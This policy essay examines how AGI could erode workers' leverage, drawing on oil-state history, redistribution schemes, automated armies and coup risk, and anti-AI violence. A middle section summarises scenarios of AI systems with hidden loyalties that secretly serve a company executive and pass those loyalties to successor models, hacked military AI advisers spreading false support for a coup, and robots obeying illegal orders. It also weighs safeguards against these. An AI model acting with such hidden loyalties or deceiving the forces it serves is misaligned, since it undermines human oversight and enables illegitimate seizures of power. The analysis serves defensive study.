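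In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful people and institutions look after everyone else because ordinary people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. Governments build schools because educated workers pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies have paid for their engineers' meals and laundry because the engineers could leave. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason, and Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove most of the second. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If taxes on AI companies came to supply the share that oil does in Saudi Arabia, about 75 per cent, the "intelligence curse", the loss of these incentives to look after people, would be taking hold.

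Kulveit and colleagues add that governments depend on people for more than taxes. Clerks interpret rules, judges bend them and soldiers can refuse orders, and an automated state would lose these restraints even if no law changed. They also warn that the obvious remedy, having the government pay everyone an income, would give it leverage over people, whereas taxpayers now have some leverage over a government that needs their money. Even a payment that looks adequate may not cover necessities, because businesses run by AI could outbid people for land and energy until necessities became unaffordable, even in a very rich economy.

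Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applies Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning to a much longer period. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only two hundred. Industry may have helped it spread by giving the rich less to fear from voters. People can divide an estate into farms without losing much, but they can't divide a car factory, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Manufacturers also wanted educated workers, so they benefited from the schools that voters demanded. Garfinkel expects automation to undo much of this. Most people would live on welfare payments and a few on investments, redistribution would disrupt production less, and strikes would no longer hurt anyone. The rich would then have more to lose from elections and less to lose from abolishing them. Garfinkel thinks, with little confidence,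 that a major decline in democracy over centuries is more likely than not. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, makes a similar case and thinks some of the decline is already visible.

All these arguments depend on wages collapsing, which is not certain. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares an economy where AI can do every essential task with one where it can do only some. If AI can do only some, workers move into the tasks that still need them, their labour becomes the bottleneck, and it again earns a substantial share of income. Labour's share falls towards zero only if AI can do every essential task. A few essential jobs that machines cannot do would thus keep society near the first case in the table.

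The owners may also need workers' savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) points out that automation takes a lot of investment, part of which comes from what workers save. Owners who impoverish workers too early therefore cut off some of their own funding. This dependence ends at what the paper calls breakaway, when income from machines alone can pay for further automation. In its model, investors who foresee breakaway may start reducing their reliance on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. The savings therefore protect workers only temporarily at best, though wages can persist after breakaway if AI makes the remaining workers productive enough.

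A more basic objection is that citizens of a democracy do not have to threaten revolt, since they can vote for higher taxes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents do business through a special kind of company. In response to the fear of gradual disempowerment, it points out that people will still elect governments, which can tax these companies and give the money to those who lose their jobs. If that is right, the third case does not end in dispossession, because voters can demand a transfer whether or not a revolt would succeed.

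However, the vote could lose its value even if elections continue. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval for its policies and can pay to change what people want. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite has a stronger incentive to keep the public divided, because it can then get the majority it needs by changing a few people's minds. With two competing elites the result is less clear, and each may prefer a united public whose views its rival would find hard to change. The value of the vote could therefore depend as much on the number of independent AI companies and parties as on electoral law.

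People in poor countries may have no such protection to lose. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, expect AI systems to allocate credit, insurance and contracts to people whose records they can check. Street traders and small farmers often have no such records. Without credit they produce even fewer, which deepens their exclusion, and they can be excluded long before a robot could do their work. Colonial powers exploited people because they needed labour, whereas an economy run by AGI might need only a poor country's land and minerals. Lechuga López and Lara regard this as the worst outcome, and think a harsher version of present inequality is more plausible, with local elites in poor countries still doing well. Neither revolt nor voting helps much, because poor people in Guatemala, for example, could overthrow their own government without gaining any share in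 an AI company in California.

### What rulers did with oil

Oil is the closest precedent for a large income that needs few workers. Irwin and colleagues use it as a warning and write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this describes Oman poorly. Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023) reports that child deaths there fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average. It compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and had also lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

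Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to whether rulers face an organised movement with mass support that tries to take over the central government. Rulers with oil money spend it on the public when they face such a threat. Within fifteen years of the threat's start, secondary school enrolment rose to 15 percentage points above its level in oil states that faced none. Separatist movements had no such effect, perhaps because public services do not satisfy a demand for independence. Nor did threats in countries without oil, whose rulers can seldom pay for both soldiers and public services.

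This strongly supports the middle case, which combines a large income with a credible threat of revolt. The third case looks worse, because Eibl and Hertog expect oil rulers who face no threat to enrich themselves and neglect everyone else. More hopefully, they find that welfare programmes tend to last once they exist, since cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. Drago and Laine doubt that this would hold under AGI, because a government could safely ignore such opposition.

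Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, so its citizens did not have to threaten revolution to get a share of the wealth. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. Norway shows that voters can keep control of a very large income that they did little to produce. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, and most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes, so the government still needs them. Nobody knows how Norway would fare if its government did not need them.

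Venezuela's history is a reason not to rely on either elections or generosity. Before Hugo Chávez came to power, it was a democracy that scholars counted among the generous oil states. Its economy later collapsed, and millions of people left. There were protests and repression but no civil war, which suggests that people who lose their livelihoods may emigrate when revolt looks hopeless. Emigration would help much less if labour had lost its value everywhere.

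Payments do not guarantee peace. None of the small Gulf emirates has had a major civil war since it became rich from oil, but Libya had an insurgency in 2011 despite a working system of transfers. The size of the payments may partly explain the difference. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving people a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict while a small share can trigger it, and that direct payments to people prevent conflict better than grants to local governments. In the table's middle case, a transfer of 50 would also fail to prevent conflict, though the formula does not explain why a small payment should be worse than none. A small payment may help people fund a rebellion without making them content.

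Researchers disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Most studies that compare countries find that oil states have worse health and schooling. Eibl and Hertog object that these studies usually adjust for income per person, which oil inflates. The adjustment compares an oil state with countries that grew rich by other means. It should be compared with the same state without oil, which would probably be poorer. Some of the few studies that avoid this problem find that oil improves human development. Income that needs no workers has therefore helped people in some countries and not in others, and "curse" is too strong a word for the average effect. For both oil and AI, a better question is what would make the owners share the income once nobody can threaten them.

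### Settlements that might last

In the nineteenth century, extending the vote could make a settlement between rich and poor last. People in today's democracies already have the vote, so a new settlement would need something else to make it last.

There is enough money for such a bargain. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that redistribution can leave every group of workers better off, because AI raises total output. Public demand for redistribution is less consistent. In British survey data in *What is Work For?* (2026), people who believe more strongly that AI will take their job favour redistribution more, but only in some groups, and in one of these the difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation. Workers who see their job mainly as a transaction are already further left on economic questions than those who value work for itself, and they are also more inclined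 to want existing political institutions dismantled.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company that bills a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, so countries without AI companies would also get some of the revenue. Cloud providers, which run the models on their computers, would check the token count. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax soon, while governments still depend on their citizens and so have an incentive to pass it. But the tax could create the condition they fear, because a government that lived on it would no longer depend on its citizens for revenue.

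Growiec and colleagues find a further weakness in a token tax. At first it could reduce inequality even more than a tax on capital, because fewer people own AI than own capital in general. But as AI software becomes plentiful, its share of income shrinks and the money goes to whoever owns the scarce chips and robots, so the tax would have less and less to collect.

Taxes on chips, robots and other capital do not fade in this way, but the owners can move their capital abroad. Acemoglu and Robinson's model has a similar limit. The rich can move their capital into untaxed production at home, so the highest workable tax is the share of income they would lose by doing so. In the table's middle case, the owners must give up 110 out of 290, or 38 per cent. If they could avoid the tax by moving their data centres abroad at a cost of 10 per cent of their income, no government could collect more than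 29. People would then still gain by revolting, whatever tax they voted for. Growiec and colleagues say that countries would have to coordinate their taxes, and mention a proposal to base companies' contributions on domestic sales, which a company cannot move abroad without giving up its customers.

How a government pays out the money also affects whether the settlement lasts. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, is simple, but no country has adopted one permanently. A fixed sum would become trivial in a fast-growing economy, so the law would have to link the payment to income from capital. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against that link, and prefer universal basic capital, in which each person holds a share in the companies or the machines. Each share's value grows with the economy without any new vote. People must not be able to sell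 their shares, or the poorest would sell first and ownership would become concentrated again.

Universal basic capital looks like the most durable of these schemes. A 38 per cent stake would pay the required 110 in the middle case. To stop the payments, a later government would have to confiscate property from every voter, which is harder than cutting a tax rate. A government that controlled the courts and had nothing to fear from the public could still do it.

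*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which also sets out a plan for deterrence by sabotage, proposes giving people power as well as money. Each citizen would hold a digital key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could switch on or lease to others. People could then refuse to supply computing power, much as workers can now refuse to work. This proposal comes closest to replacing the bargaining power that workers would lose to AGI. It would work only while the elite could not obtain enough chips that run without these keys, and an elite planning to dispossess people would look for such chips first.

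Companies can also make promises, such as to give away profits above some very high level. OpenAI's original structure was meant to distribute profits above a cap to the world if AGI came to dominate the economy. Drago and Laine noted in April 2025 that OpenAI was already changing the structure to remove the limits. Such a promise matters only when profits are very large, and that is when it is least reliable if the company can amend it.

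Some politicians would rather slow AI down. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments deal with AI and work, cites a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, announced by the American politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A moratorium would not share out any wealth, but it could keep wages up while people still have some power to bargain. It would be most useful if the country spent the time setting up shares or keys, because the owners have the strongest reason to agree to them before *p* falls. But if laboratories abroad kept working, the country might end up trying to tax or bargain with owners who lived elsewhere.

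## Whether a small group could use force without human soldiers

An elite can ignore everyone else only if a revolt is almost hopeless, and in the earlier example revolt became hopeless mainly because machines had replaced soldiers and police. No ruler has ever had such a force. Rulers have depended on people who could refuse an order, and sometimes did. In 2000, crowds from across Serbia gathered in Belgrade to demand that Slobodan Milošević leave power, and police outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire on them. Some officers later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd, according to *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Harvard Magazine's profile of the political scientist Erica Chenoweth.

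### How much refusal matters

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. When governments responded with violence, defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. The study counted defections only when the security forces failed on a large scale to carry out the regime's orders, not when a few members deserted.

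The fourfold figure probably overstates what defections achieve, because soldiers also change sides when they see who is about to win. The 53 per cent may be too high as well, since historians seldom record peaceful movements that a government crushed at the start. Nonviolence had no significant effect on defections, although Stephan and Chenoweth had expected peaceful crowds to win over more soldiers than armed rebels do.

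Soldiers defected in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without defections. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials abandoned the regime although the security forces did not. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid. A ruler who automated only the army would therefore still be vulnerable to officials and workers, and would have to automate much of the government and the economy to be safe from them.

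Refusal has become less common even without robots. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020), which extends the data to 2019, shows that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65 per cent in the 1990s and fell below 34 per cent after 2010. Only 8 per cent of armed campaigns succeeded after 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard, reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

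In 2020 Chenoweth mostly blamed the movements for their falling success rate. The average campaign at its peak involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers relied more on street protests than on strikes, and they used social media, which the authorities could watch. By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to the decline in defections. Governments had purged officers of doubtful loyalty and trained the rest to resist sympathy for a crowd. Some brought in foreigners. Bahrain used Saudi troops, and the movement there failed even though more than 3.5 per cent of the population had joined it, a share that had almost always been enough before. Robots, which have no family ties to protesters, would take the same policy further.

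In the earlier example, people whose wages had collapsed stopped gaining from revolt once its chance of success fell below about 4 per cent. Armed revolt's success rate of 8 per cent was not far above that level, even before any army had replaced its soldiers. The chance for a typical population may be lower than 8 per cent, because people who see no hope don't start a campaign and the data only include campaigns that started.

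### Weapons and political power

In *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, an essay first published in 2013, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that once autonomous drones cost less than infantry, a few rich people could do as they liked to everyone else, whatever the public thought of them. In 1400, he writes, the best soldier was a mounted archer, a nobleman who had trained all his life. Then a farmer with two weeks' training and a gun could shoot him off his horse. For centuries afterwards, armies needed large numbers of ordinary people, and rulers had to motivate them. Even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support. Guerrillas with cheap rifles could wear down rich countries, which spent far more on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan than their opponents did.

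The dates don't fit this very well. Mounted archers dominated the steppe, not western Europe, and most of the states that first fought with guns were monarchies where few people could vote. Smith's later essay, Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*, cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that gunpowder wars favoured states with large bureaucracies, because they could collect more tax to pay for fighting. So for about three centuries, guns may have strengthened states more than ordinary people.

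The mass conscript army is a better candidate. An essay in UnHerd traces the political importance of organised citizens' fighting power to the French Revolution and argues that this power is now fading. The best evidence that ordinary people gained from this power comes from taxes. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass mobilisation for war led to demands that the rich pay more tax, to make the burden of war fairer. According to *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their later book in The New Rambler, the top rate of income tax in advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent.

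Wider suffrage might explain this instead, since many countries extended the vote in the same period. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) tests both explanations using two centuries of inheritance taxes. It compares how these taxes changed in countries that mobilised or extended the vote with how they changed in countries that did not (a difference-in-differences design). It finds very strong evidence that mobilisation raised these taxes and little evidence that wider suffrage did. This qualifies Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Britain, because part of the rise in taxes there between 1867 and 1927 followed a world war as well as wider suffrage.

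The poor won these taxes because governments were conscripting them while the rich kept their money, rather than because they threatened revolt. This unequal sacrifice made a strong case for compensation. Canadians for Tax Fairness, describing Scheve and Stasavage's book, notes that people no longer find this case persuasive when technology lets governments fight with fewer soldiers. An army of machines would remove the case altogether. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) finds, in data on up to 18 countries, that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The owners of AGI would very likely have those resources.

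The main objection to Smith is that cheap drones also arm the weak. A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that small warheads, autonomous drones and narrow AI are making weapons with longer range and greater lethality much cheaper, which will make insurgents harder to fight. That would make life more dangerous for an elite and its staff. But if Smith is right, the gun gave ordinary people influence because rulers needed many of them to carry it. Neither side needs people to carry autonomous drones, so cheap ones could make a revolt bloodier without restoring that influence.

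### How far automation has gone

Drones already cause most daily casualties in Ukraine, according to a military analyst Smith quoted in late 2025. Both sides have made a strip 20 to 25 kilometres deep along the front too dangerous for large numbers of infantry. Most Ukrainian units have a platoon or more of ground robots. In *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, DeLong (2026) largely agrees with Smith that armies with drones now wear down armies without them, but adds that nobody has a sound doctrine for wars in which both sides have drones.

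These machines still depend on people. As of November 2025, Ukraine had experimented with autonomous swarms, but human pilots still flew the drones, and skilled pilots were scarce enough to limit how many drones could fly at once. Because the enemy can jam a radio link, many drones trailed a fibre-optic cable, and their operators had to stay fairly near the front. Fog and rain still grounded many drones, and armies then relied on artillery. Armies in 2026 have therefore moved many people back from the front without replacing them with machines, and pilots, mechanics and drivers can all refuse to work for a coup.

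*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives a reason to expect slow progress. AI works best in orderly institutions, so armies that adopt it will probably need more procedure and administration, and may become too complex to manage. A small group that wanted to do without soldiers could then depend on administrators instead. That dependence protects people only as long as AI can't do the administration too.

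Cost may also slow the shift from soldiers to machines. Smith expects machines to replace soldiers partly because soldiers become more expensive as wages rise. If AGI made most human labour nearly worthless, soldiers would become cheaper instead, and an elite could hire plenty of guards. But Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour after mass production, a wage few people could live on. An elite worried about loyalty might also pay extra for robots because human guards could have relatives in the crowd.

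### How AI could make a coup easier

In established democracies, officers rarely attempt coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove the need for soldiers' consent in three ways.

The simplest way is to use robots that openly obey the head of state. Suppose that, during a confrontation with a rival power, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. The robots might then obey an illegal order that a human battalion would refuse. As the army's lawful commander, a head of state has a respectable reason to ask for such obedience, and the request is easier to justify in an emergency. The same could happen in the civil service if a president replaced officials with AI systems that put presidential instructions first.

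An AI system might also appear to serve the army while secretly serving an executive of the company that made it. If AI systems design their own successors, this hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and reach the army years later. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that such a deception would be hard to carry out without coworkers noticing, and that the deceptions researchers had trained into AI systems were easy to discover. Detection methods should also improve. But if AI takes over the work of AI researchers, fewer coworkers will be there to notice, and outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

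Finally, a few people might have capabilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design that nobody else has. In a mild example from 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company first gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems. This use was defensive, and sharing a capability with several independent organisations is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommend, but one private company decided who could protect themselves first.

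A plotter could seize power while controlling only part of the army. Armed groups and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene. A president could also carry out a coup without robots or fighting, by using AI to win elections by large margins, prosecute opponents selectively and remove the courts' powers one at a time.

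The argument that a small group could use force without human soldiers is strongest for machines that openly obey the group, because this requires no deception and no great lead over other companies. It does require armies to field machines that can replace soldiers, which they have not yet done. The argument is more speculative for machines with hidden loyalties. Exclusive access to the most capable AI is unlikely to give a group a decisive advantage while several companies remain within months of one another.

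### A short coup or a long war

A coup that succeeds quickly usually involves little fighting, unlike a war. Officers usually don't want to fight one another, so each tries to join the side they expect the others to join, and plotters try to look as though they have already won. Davidson and colleagues imagine officers hacking an AI adviser that most of the army relies on and using it to tell every unit that the coup has broad support. If everyone believes the message, the coup may be over in a day with few deaths.

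War becomes likely when an attempt to seize power only partly succeeds. In July 1936, Spanish generals rose against the republic, expecting a quick victory. The rising failed in Madrid and Barcelona, the army and the police split, and each side kept territory and weapons. The civil war that followed lasted almost three years and killed hundreds of thousands of people.

Automation could make such a split less likely. If a plotter needs ten battalions, and each independently obeys with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. In almost every other case the force divides. If the plotter instead uses robots that run on a single system, which also obeys with probability 0.9, the whole force obeys nine times in ten and otherwise none of it does. Real battalions watch one another, so they divide less often than this calculation implies. Even so, replacing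 ten separate decisions with one makes a successful coup more likely and a civil war less likely.

The proposed safeguards are meant to restore some of the lost independence. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of them to stage a coup. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI systems. Independent auditors with access to the training data and the model's inner workings would look for such loyalties. AI companies would need security that their own senior executives could not bypass. Governments would avoid merging AI development into one national project unless that was necessary to reduce other dangers.

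An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a soldier, since nobody could frighten it or threaten its family. But it would be hard to decide what counts as illegal when, say, the president and the supreme court disagree. Generals may also be unwilling to buy a weapon that can refuse their orders. Davidson and colleagues concede that overly cautious rules would make AI less useful, and so easier for an ambitious leader to remove.

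Using several suppliers makes it harder for a plotter to capture a whole army but, less obviously, makes it more likely that a plotter captures part of one. Suppose a plotter has a 10 per cent chance of secretly capturing any one supplier's system. If one supplier equips the whole army, the plotter has a 10 per cent chance of controlling all of it. If two independent suppliers equip half each, the chance of controlling all of it falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of controlling exactly half is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Most plotters would probably not act with half an army. Davidson and colleagues expect safeguards to work partly because many people who would seize power if it were easy won't take large risks to get it. But a plotter who went ahead anyway would start a war between two armies of machines. Using several suppliers still looks worthwhile, because a risk of war that deters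 most plotters is better than a coup nobody can resist, but measures that help prevent dictatorship don't necessarily prevent war.

### Ruling people who do not cooperate

Controlling a country is harder than seizing its capital, and mechanized armies have a poor record of doing it. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers defeated 81 per cent of the insurgents they fought before the First World War but only 40 per cent afterwards. For other states the figure fell from 80 to 33 per cent.

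Lyall and Wilson mainly blame mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies took or bought their food from local people, often brutally, and in doing so learned the languages, the local feuds and who might collaborate. A mechanised army brings its own fuel and food, lives on large bases and needs many of its soldiers to run the vehicles. It therefore struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders. When it punishes both, bystanders have less reason to stay out of the insurgency.

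Between 1918 and 2005, armies in the most mechanised quarter had about half the expected chance of victory of those in the least mechanised quarter, though the estimated reduction ranges from 7 to 89 per cent. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while other states won 41 of 103. The helicopter comparison is weaker evidence because governments may send helicopters to wars that are already going badly. The mechanisation estimate avoids this problem because Lyall and Wilson measured each army's vehicles a year before the war began.

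Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had about ten soldiers for each vehicle, and the 101st Air Assault Division had about 68. The 101st ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot, and set up an anonymous telephone line for tips. The force that included the 4th averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles, despite having 75 per cent more soldiers. The 101st learned more and did better against the insurgents. But the 4th also had to control Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace, and Lyall and Wilson call the comparison only suggestive.

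*Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl, 2023) finds no relation between mechanisation and civilian deaths from 1989 to 2016. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* reports that American armoured units had lower civilian casualty rates than units on foot, perhaps because a crew behind armour has more time to decide whether to shoot. A robot could take longer still, because nobody inside it is in danger. These findings weaken the part of Lyall and Wilson's explanation that says mechanised armies can't tell insurgents from bystanders, since such armies should kill more civilians. They don't disprove the main result, because they concern civilian deaths rather than who won.

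AI surveillance might remove the handicap. It could read messages, track faces and search payment records on a scale that no secret police force could staff. An elite ruling its own country would also start with advantages that the Americans lacked in Iraq, such as knowing the language and having the tax records. Lyall and Wilson estimate that being a foreign occupier reduces the chance of victory by 59 per cent, a reduction that would not apply to a domestic elite.

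However, much of what the 101st learned came from people who chose to talk, partly because they saw soldiers sharing their risks. Lyall and Wilson concluded that technology could not replace this local knowledge. They wrote before modern AI, but a phone's location still doesn't reveal whether its owner would hide a rebel, and people who expect surveillance can leave their phones at home or report their neighbours falsely. AI is likely to be most effective against movements that organise online, and least effective against small groups whose members have known one another for years.

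A ruler might also stop caring who is guilty. Lyall and Wilson suggest that difficulty identifying insurgents may explain why frustrated governments often turn to mass killing. Such killing harms governments that need workers and taxpayers. An elite that needed neither would lose much less, so AI could make local knowledge unnecessary even if it never provided that knowledge.

### Companies against states

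A president and a chief executive both belong to the AI-enabled elite, but only the president already commands an army. The government can withhold licences from the chief executive's company, take it over or put its managers on trial. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, in The New Atlantis, notes that a monopoly on legitimate force came to define the modern state.

Davidson and colleagues describe how a company might overcome this. Its AI automates one industry after another until it owns factories and large numbers of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots build small drones, which disable the country's leadership. This would work only if the government waited until the company had an enormous lead and the chips, power and factories to use it, and if intelligence agencies and the company's rivals missed the danger.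 A hidden loyalty to the executive in the army's own systems would be a shorter route, since the state would have paid for the weapons.

The East India Company, an English trading company with a royal charter, shows that a business can become a military power. It came to control Bengal after its victory at Plassey in 1757, and won the right to collect taxes there in 1765. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and ruled much of the subcontinent.

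But the East India Company conquered divided states thousands of miles from London and never fought the British government. Parliament rescued it from bankruptcy in 1773 in return for more control, and later took away its trading monopoly. In 1857 a large part of its Indian army mutinied, and the next year the Crown took over its territories. The company was vulnerable both to the state that had chartered it and to its own soldiers. A company with an army of robots would be vulnerable only to the state. Like the East India Company, it might also obey the government at home while dominating weaker countries abroad.

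Recent American disputes over government use of AI look more like contract disputes than contests of force. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video lapse after thousands of employees protested, and other contractors carried on the work. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

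Like the Belgrade police, the company refused to take part in certain uses of force. Davidson and colleagues hope that contract terms like these will restrain governments, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. The dispute shows how hard a government can press a supplier to change them. It also suggests that, for now, an AI-enabled coup is more likely to come from a head of state than from a company acting alone. A head of state already has lawful command of the army and needs only a supplier willing to sell machines that will carry out any order.

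## How anger at AI turns into violence, and how far it has gone

A revolt against the owners of AI would have a better chance today than after machines replace soldiers, because armies still depend on people who can refuse an order. Nobody has started one, and the violence up to late 2026 consists of a few attacks, apparently by individuals or very small groups, even though a large part of the public dislikes or fears AI. That dislike would have to escalate through several steps to become a war, and most past movements stopped long before that point.

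### From grievance to organised fighting

Anger at AI starts with a harm, such as a lost job, a polluted well or the fear of something worse to come. The harm need not be real. In 2020, people who believed that 5G phone signals spread covid-19 attacked about 90 phone masts in Britain. Angry people also need someone to blame, because they can't attack a trend in the labour market. And they have to conclude that courts, elections and public meetings won't help them, since legal methods are much safer than violence. Most movements stop before they turn violent, either because they win something or because their members lose interest.

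A few people may turn violent at this point on their own. To fight a government, though, they need leaders who can turn scattered complaints into demands, and an organisation that can raise money, recruit strangers and survive the arrest of its founders. They also need weapons, and usually somewhere to keep them that the police can't reach. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on research into social movements that likewise suggests whether people mobilise depends on a combination of ideas, resources and political openings, not on shared opinions alone.

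Violent opponents of technology have generally failed to build such an organisation. The Earth Liberation Front, a loose network of environmental activists, carried out 239 major arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010 but never formed an army or held territory. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to bring down industrial society but worked alone. His 16 bombs killed three people in 17 years.

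A movement passes six steps on the way to organised fighting: a harm, a culprit, closed channels of redress, leaders, organisation and weapons. If half the movements that reached each step got through it, only 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.6 per cent, would end in fighting. But the steps are not independent, so a movement can look harmless for years and then pass several at once. A government that fires on a crowd, for example, convinces people that peaceful protest is useless, and may in the same week drive politicians and army officers over to the rebels.

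### Displaced professionals as leaders

In Heath's scenario in Small Wars Journal, professionals displaced by AGI lead a discontented public. Heath argues that elites can usually manage popular anger while they work together, and that the danger comes when they split over who gets the good positions. He sees the beginnings of this in the United States, where more than half of graduates are underemployed ten years after finishing college and trust in government has rarely risen above 20 per cent since 2008.

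Heath thinks democracies may be especially vulnerable because they are less willing than autocracies to purge or imprison ambitious people who can't find elite positions. They could restrict access to college, as China has, but free societies would hardly tolerate that. They could also create jobs for graduates, but that would encourage more people to seek elite careers and make control of the state more valuable.

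Heath is not cautious enough about the figure of 75 per cent for political collapse in such societies. Turchin's research group collects cases of societies that slid into crisis. It can easily miss societies that had poor workers and frustrated elites but got through without much trouble, because historians give less attention to uneventful decades. Nobody knows how many such cases are missing, but if the collection holds 100 crises, 75 of which ended in collapse, and leaves out 200 societies that faced the same pressures without a crisis, the true rate would be 75 out of 300, or 25 per cent.

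The figure also has no time frame. A 75 per cent risk spread evenly over fifty years is less than 3 per cent a year, which is serious but is not a forecast of war in the next decade.

Some historians criticise Turchin's method because they doubt that anyone can measure the same things in ancient Rome and modern America. His index of political stress multiplies three quantities: the public's potential to mobilise, the potential of frustrated elites to do so, and the financial distress of the state. Researchers have to estimate each one from substitutes such as relative wages, the number of people competing for elite posts, and public debt. A researcher who chooses the substitutes after the event will probably find some that fit. In Turchin's favour, he published a forecast in 2010 that the United States would become more unstable over the following decade, and the riots of 2020 and the attack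 on the Capitol in January 2021 followed. But "unstable" could describe many outcomes, and neither event came close to civil war, so this one success does little to support a precise percentage.

The index multiplies its three components, so AGI could either raise or lower it. If AGI doubled both the public's and the elites' potential to mobilise, but taxes on a booming economy cut the state's financial distress to a fifth, the index would fall to 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 of its earlier level. Heath's scenario therefore seems to require that the government fail to collect much of the new wealth, and Heath expects the wealthy to block such taxes.

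Displaced professionals can also organise without rebelling. Jedlička thinks skilled workers may be better placed to resist than the workers earlier machines replaced, and cites the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. They could pressure the studios because the studios still needed scripts. Such professionals would have less to bargain with after AGI, which is when Heath expects them to revolt.

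### Harm without an obvious culprit

Many people harmed by AI may be unable to say who harmed them. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) summarises a theory by the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who calls this problem the accountability gap. An AI system spreads a decision over so many people and institutions that no one person clearly made it. If a computer refuses someone's claim for benefits, for example, the official on the telephone did not decide the case, and the engineers who designed the system had never heard of the claimant.

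Veilleux-Lepage sorts the resulting grievances into three kinds. Some are economic, and concern lost jobs, concentrated wealth, and the water and electricity that data centres use. Others concern the state, which may use AI for surveillance and killing, or fail to control a technology that some people expect to wipe out humanity. The rest are personal, such as the loss of a profession that gave someone standing, or the suicide of a child who had become attached to a chatbot. AI also spreads faster than regulators and courts adapt, so people with a complaint may not yet have anywhere to take it.

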